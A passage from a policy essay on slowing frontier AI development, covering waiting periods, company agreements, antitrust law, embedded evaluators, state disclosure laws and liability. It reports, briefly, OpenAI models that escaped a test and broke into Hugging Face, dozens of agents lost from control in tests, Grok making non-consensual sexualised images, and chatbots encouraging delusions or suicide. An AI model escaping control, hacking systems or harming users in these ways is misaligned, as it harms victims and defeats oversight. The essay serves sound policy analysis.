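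Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had published similar estimates a day earlier. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he looked at two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
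| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. If that modelling exaggerates how much AI will speed up research, both estimates could be wrong in the same way. Lifland also stresses that his figures are midpoints of very wide ranges. He generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

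By this measure, the six-week delay to pretraining achieves much less, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei can still be right that the delay is substantial for the business, because six weeks can use up much of a lead of a few months while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

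A wait also delays that date much less if only one company observes it. If Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait alone and a competitor is a week behind, the competitor may get there first. It would then be what Fudenberg and Koh call the leader, on which the danger depends.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 126-day wait would add only about a third of a year, even if everyone observed it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

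Besides the benefit of delay, a waiting period gives a company time to test a model before thousands of copies start working on the company's own systems. It also lets the company practise a technique it could extend later, which Lifland counts as an advantage. Fourteen days is enough for many automated tests, but probably not for finding problems that appear only when a model works on something for weeks.

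The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a developer should have to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Outsiders could then find faults that the company had missed, and competitors would know more about each other's progress, which makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But some models may be too dangerous to release. In April, for example, Patel's rule would have forced Anthropic to choose between releasing Mythos Preview and not using it for further research.

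Any waiting period also needs a clear starting point. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, and could start the wait with an early version, then keep improving it for weeks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes that the developer send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a version's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. It could keep training, but a later version would have a different fingerprint and need its own wait. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, with exceptions for emergencies, such as when a company needs a newly repaired model to stop one already causing damage.

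## Agreements between companies and checks by outsiders

A waiting period slows dangerous AI much more if every leading developer observes it, so developers need an agreement and a way to check that the others are keeping it. They can agree on many things without a new law. Sharing warnings is fairly easy because a company gives up little. Agreeing to slow down is much harder, partly because American law may forbid it.

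### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum has a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share safety information, including warnings about threats and weaknesses in their models.

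For example, a member that discovers a new jailbreak can describe it to the others, who try it on their own models and fix them before attackers spread it. Members could also combine their records of suspicious accounts to catch fraudsters who split their work between developers. This is harder to arrange than sharing a jailbreak, because the developers have to work out which accounts at different companies belong to the same people, and may have to share customers' personal data to do it.

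Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the public knows very little about how the Forum's members share information. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the agreement has prevented any attacks. The six members Felstead lists are all American, so a warning shared only among them will not reach the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models.

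In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than it expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which limited their mistakes but also made them less useful.

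A competitor may test for something the developer has overlooked. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update that April, but Anthropic tested for it in the exercise. Both companies tested only models that were already public, however, so the results came too late to affect those releases. Felstead hopes clearer legal protection would encourage the companies to share models earlier.

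Competitors can also write common standards. Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, gives the example of encryption, where companies such as IBM developed strong early methods that became American standards and then spread abroad. AI companies could similarly standardize their risk reports, which are hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic rate different things.

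### Where cooperation starts to look like a cartel

Antitrust law stops competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them.

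Felstead thinks companies can probably test each other's models, share incident reports and build models together for safety research without serious legal trouble. Sharing release dates or planned prices is riskier, because companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without a formal agreement. This complicates testing unreleased models, since a competitor might work out when one will go on sale.

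An agreement between companies can be illegal even when its intentions are good. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price so that both could afford safety research would still be fixing prices. If they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market.

A joint pause carries the most legal risk because companies that agree to delay new models limit what customers can buy, much as a cartel limits production to raise prices. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and added safeguards. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme.

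| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if one of their models fails | High, because a court may see it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tells the others when a model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
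| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes them pause | None for companies that comply |

The most reliable private arrangements are also the riskiest legally. Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that firm commitments, monitoring and penalties make a pause effective but also help prove that competitors made an agreement.

Companies could argue that a pause protects the public. A society of engineers made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It had banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the companies'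 business. But companies would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Even if federal officials approved of the pause, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue.

### Proposed exemptions

The simplest proposal is to give companies legal protection when they share safety information. A 2015 law already lets American companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. Federal agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

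The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to joint research projects, but it does not cover agreements to restrict output, so an agreement to pause would need further legal protection. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act faster than Congress by publishing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Guidance would show how the agencies intend to enforce the law, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

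The case for protecting shared warnings is strong, because customers lose almost nothing when companies tell each other about a jailbreak. An exemption for pauses is easier to abuse. Three leading companies could declare a danger just as a cheaper rival was about to catch up, and use the pause to protect their prices. This risk is a good reason for a public body, rather than the companies, to decide when a pause starts and ends. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and thinks a law requiring the pause would be the cleanest solution.

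### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a lawful agreement is weak if a company can secretly break it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards slower AI development. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

Such access could reveal problems that a company's own reports leave out. For instance, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems might have noticed that the biology filters were off on the contractor platforms.

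Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October 2026, and the next month OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
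| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Each organisation publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's access to Anthropic appears broader than the access under OpenAI's arrangement, but the latter relies less on a single organisation. A problem could still fall outside all four of its agreed scopes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but they have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

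Two reports that METR published on 5 November give an early idea of what outsiders can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important question, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

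In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is reasonable because a public report on how to automate AI research could make the race faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the important ones. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot see most of the evidence.

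In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR's staff too small and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

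The number of evaluators matters because they cannot inspect everything. Suppose a company breaks its promise in ten training runs and the evaluators examine a random 5% of all runs. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they could examine 20%, it would fall to about 11%. Evaluators could do better by focusing on suspicious runs, but a company that knows where they will look can hide violations elsewhere.

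METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, so Gyges's objections are strongest against treating it as a regulator. They are weaker against using METR to find and publish problems, which it has already done. Being at both companies could also help METR compare them, although it makes the industry depend heavily on one nonprofit.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies made several rounds of safety promises before 2026. Sixteen companies eventually signed eight commitments that the White House introduced in 2023, including commitments on testing models, protecting their weights and marking AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

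OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the public could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company had poor security, because companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored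 only 52%.

The criteria were demanding, and the Seoul promise did not require companies to meet them. The promise still produced documents that outsiders could compare and criticise, many of which might not otherwise have existed. But the comparison included no framework from eight of the signatories, and a company could keep the promise by publishing a vague one. Voluntary promises seem to work best when they require something visible, such as a document, and much less well when they require a company to spend money on something whose results nobody can see.

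### The agreements of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development across the industry. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people with the most influence over the pace of development were saying that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such tools even before the government got involved.

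The chief executives reached their agreement in nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

The four had agreed on a direction but had set no speed limit, starting date or penalty for cheating. This vagueness weakened the agreement but probably also reduced the antitrust risk, since four people who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to limit their companies' output. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show that they had wanted regulation that favoured them or had been trying to influence the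 election.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, while Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because OpenAI can invite evaluators into its offices without anyone's permission, but an agreement between companies to limit how fast they develop AI is legally much riskier.

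The agreement has had some effect. Felstead notes that no developer complied with a 2023 open letter asking them all to stop training their most powerful models for six months, despite its tens of thousands of signatures. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in evaluators after their leaders' statements. But Anthropic delayed its next model on its own in November, and by then Amodei was asking for a law to make other companies wait too.

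On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
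2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's message to companies as "police yourselves".

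The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies and the White House agreed on in December. By the end of that month, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee meet.

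These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company can also hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. Since the standards are internal, six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of standards, at least until their meetings produce common ones. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not signatories.

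### Should companies lead?

Jade Leung, then a researcher in AI governance, argued in 2018 that companies should lead the early stages of governing AI. Governments write rules slowly, often lack technical knowledge and have limited power beyond their borders. AI companies see new capabilities first and already work in many countries. Leung also argued that companies have selfish reasons to act responsibly, such as avoiding badly designed regulation and keeping customers and staff who care about safety.

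One of Leung's examples was DNA synthesis, where companies began screening orders voluntarily and the US government made screening official policy a few years later. Some suppliers still do not screen. AI safety frameworks have also moved from voluntary practice into some laws. Leung accepted that some companies care little about safety and can neglect it without consequences. She added that companies cannot pass laws and often need outsiders to monitor them.

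In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, a rule requiring everyone to adopt Anthropic's existing practices would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. Karpf would rather see public agencies such as the FTC use their powers to hold companies liable for harm.

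Karpf is especially doubtful about Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such power, and they may also want to work there. He says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that an evaluator doing similar work beside its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He expects the relationship to be closer to the one between Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its misleading accounts.

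METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence against Karpf's prediction. The evidence is limited because METR still agreed that the risk was low and Anthropic did not have to give up a product. A much harder test would come if an evaluator concluded that a nearly finished model was too dangerous to use.

Leung is more convincing about who should develop the first tests and safeguards, since few people outside the companies know enough to do it well, but Karpf is more convincing about enforcement. Companies can write a good standard and keep most of their promises while one capable competitor ignores the standard, and neither the September agreement nor the Accord gives anyone the power to make that competitor comply.

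## What national law adds

A law can do things to an AI developer that no competitor can. It can bind a company that does not want to cooperate, force developers to disclose what they know, stop a release, and make whoever causes a harm pay for it.

### A chatbot that did not refuse

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, people began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the edited pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

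Other developers' safeguards could not prevent this. When Reuters reporters later tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. But the women in the photographs had not chosen to use Grok, and anyone who wanted such a picture needed only one chatbot that would make it.

Governments responded within about two weeks.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
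|---|---|
| 9 | X limits Grok's image tool in public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

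X's first step left the tool available to anyone who paid. X restricted it more broadly five days later, after two countries had blocked Grok and while Ofcom was considering penalties of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The timing suggests that government pressure mattered, although X was also facing a great deal of public anger.

The restriction only partly worked. Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing such pictures in large numbers, but in private conversations the chatbot still made sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, including some in which reporters said the person pictured had not consented.

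Regulators could move quickly because they already had laws that covered online platforms. In 2025, Britain's Parliament had also made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, but the government brought that offence into force only after the Grok scandal.

### What developers have to disclose

The problem with the Grok images was obvious, but regulators know too little about many other AI risks to write good rules. Amodei accepted this argument against early legislation in 2023 and 2024, when he feared that a law would burden companies with pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices, so that lawmakers could learn enough to write more precise rules later.

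California took this approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes the dilemma behind the law. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to publish the evidence, which officials can then check.

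New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The European Union (EU) has its own rules for general-purpose models. In the table, the duties under California's law come from its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of the AGORA archive of AI policies, and the penalty comes from the law firm ZwillGen. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's law.

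| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the company's revenue |
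| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
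| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, so it would need to prove 300 violations to reach that sum. Small penalties can still change a company's behaviour, because a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could also drive away customers. But a developer that expected to earn $50 million a week from a new model would lose about $7 million by delaying it for a day, which is more than one Californian fine.

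SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework and follow it, both of which were previously voluntary. It is harder to show that the law changed how the largest companies behave, because they already had frameworks, as the law's text notes. It probably has more effect on companies that had published little and on any company tempted to drop a promise quietly, since a developer that significantly changes its framework must now publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

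### An incident the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report under SB 53, the state's first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

This follows from the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attackers at Hugging Face reached five customer datasets, which is serious for the company but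 far below those thresholds.

An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes many of the near misses from which investigators could learn. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside the law for the same reason. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, published in June, copies much of California's definition, so it might have missed both cases.

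An incident report to the state may not reach the victim. California's SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it does not require a developer to notify a foreign government if the developer's AI agent breaks into that government's website.

Open-weight models create another gap. Reporting rules assume the developer can see how people use its model, but it cannot do so once the weights are public (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology).

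Prosecutors can sometimes obtain information that the reporting rules don't require. On 30 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena was part of a wider investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

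Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of losing control of agents during tests, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. If that is right, OpenAI disclosed roughly three times as many incidents when an official with legal powers questioned it.

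Even then, the state says OpenAI's answers were incomplete. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and censored messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its efforts since the attack had been "extensive and transparent". A court will have to decide which account is more accurate, and that takes far longer than the 15 days SB 53 allows for a report.

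### Who checks the reports

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that SB 53 gave the state no systematic way to check whether companies were keeping their promises. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Illinois tried to fill this gap with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

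Khan examines a similar requirement in a federal plan that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The auditor would also check whether the developer followed its own framework, and a developer can pass easily if its framework promises little.

There are also very few people qualified to do this work. Governments often use private assessors when they have thousands of products to check, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Khan suggests that government staff could audit them directly, which might be quicker to arrange and would avoid the conflict of interest.

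The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests other remedies. Companies could pay into a common fund instead of paying their own evaluators, and an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the top-rated ones to companies at random, so that no company could choose a lenient one. Evaluators would also publish their view of the company's risk report and say whether its redactions were reasonable. These measures address evaluators' incentives better than an annual visit does, but they still require enough competent evaluators.

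An annual audit is also slow compared with how often the industry releases models. A developer that releases a major model every two months would release six between audits.

### Power to stop a model

Disclosure and audits can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone must also have the power to stop it. In the EU, the Commission can already order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the two leading developers have made three competing proposals on this.

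| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Amodei's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body | The developer and at least one independent evaluator, perhaps with a government agency later | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Power over a public release | None; CAISI can only recommend changes | An agency could fine the developer or seek a ban, in circumstances the law lists | The government could block it |
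| Power over internal training | None | None in its list of remedies | The government could block it |

Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on research. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The agency could act if:

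- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

In these cases it could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In an extreme case it could restrict a model that people were already using.

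Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on listed violations rather than on its own opinion of the risk. Limiting the agency to listed violations would make it hard for an official to punish a company for political reasons, but it would also leave the agency powerless if it saw a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

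Amodei's November outline, described by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes further. It would require developers to admit embedded evaluators and to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before a release. It would also put a legal speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, on AI that improves itself. To slow the whole industry, Amodei would have an agency block models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology industry newsletter, notes that Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer, and calls the result something close to a licence to train.

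OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision to the developer, which would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan considers this the plan's weakest point. If developers submitted 16 models a year and CAISI could test only ten on time, the other six could be released untested. The rule would therefore protect the public less as CAISI's workload grew. Khan would rather give CAISI a limited extension.

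More money would help, but perhaps not enough. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running tests is fairly cheap, but hiring experts is expensive. If CAISI had to match the $400,000 that Karpf says Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, 100 experts would cost $40 million, before any spending on equipment for secret work. CAISI would also have to recruit from the companies it tests, so Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules and a cooling-off period for people moving between CAISI and those companies.

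### When officials misuse the power

Critics of state control can point to the June 2026 order that forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models over what the company thought were minor flaws. An agency with permanent power to block models might use it to punish a company that criticised the president or help one whose owner supported him.

The same episode supports passing a law, because the government could already stop a model without one. A good law would make officials give their reasons, apply the same test to every developer and defend their decisions promptly before a judge. Amodei asks for a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". These protections would reduce the danger but not remove it, because they depend on strong courts and on officials who respect them.

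Simpler rules are another protection, because they leave officials less to decide. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes. That would leave 5% for everything else. Auditors inside the company could check those shares without judging how dangerous a model was.

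This rule is crude because a company could make dangerous progress with the last 5%, or have to stop a harmless project because its allowance had run out. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month (about 11% over a year). Independent assessors would judge whether a company was below the limit. They admit that this rule would be "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because the assessment is subjective. An official who wants to stop a company can dispute a probability more easily than a share of its computing power.

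### Making the developer pay

A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if regulators never learn how its models work. Liability therefore reduces how much regulators need to know, because the developer chooses the precautions and a court judges them afterwards.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on two laws that predate modern AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Attorney General Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is the externality problem in legal form. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

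It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, for each proven violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $400,000 if the court counts each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counts each of a million Californians whom OpenAI misled.

OpenAI announced that its own model had attacked Hugging Face, so California does not have to prove who did it. The state still has to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful or deceptive, or endangered the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI's security was so poor. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.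 That reply may not help OpenAI in court, but it is a fair criticism of lawsuits as a way to govern an industry, because a court order against OpenAI might worry Anthropic and Google but would not bind them.

Causation is much harder to prove when a person's actions come between the model's output and the harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege, among other things, that the chatbot encouraged delusions and helped with suicide or failed to discourage it.

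Suppose that 100 people in a large group of troubled users would attempt suicide without a chatbot, and that 150 do so with one. The chatbot has caused 50 attempts. But nobody can tell from these numbers which 50, and for any one of the 150 the chance that the chatbot made the difference is only a third. An American civil court usually asks whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm, so on this evidence alone every one of the 150 could lose. In general, if the chatbot multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a particular case is

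*(R − 1) / R*

which exceeds one half only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk.

Better evidence, such as a transcript showing that the chatbot discouraged a particular person from seeking help, can change the result of a lawsuit. But the company usually holds the records, and a lawyer may have to fight to get them. A state that sues over deceptive business practices has an easier task than a grieving family because it generally does not have to prove that the deception injured any particular person.

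Displacement gives a developer another defence. If a criminal could have got the same help from an open-weight model, the developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Courts have sometimes rejected such arguments when several wrongdoers could each have caused the harm, but those precedents are harder to apply when the alternative was a free model that the criminal never tried. For harms such as a fall in trainee jobs, there may be no wrongful act to sue over.

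Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion in damage, so once the damage exceeds the company's worth, a bigger disaster costs it nothing more. Khan adds that paying damages after a biological attack does not undo it. Liability therefore works better alongside testing than as a replacement for it. Amodei and OpenAI reject a blanket exemption from liability for companies that follow the rules, though Khan notes that OpenAI never says what standard of care a court should apply.

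### Whether the rules protect large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", or regulation that companies shape to serve themselves. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

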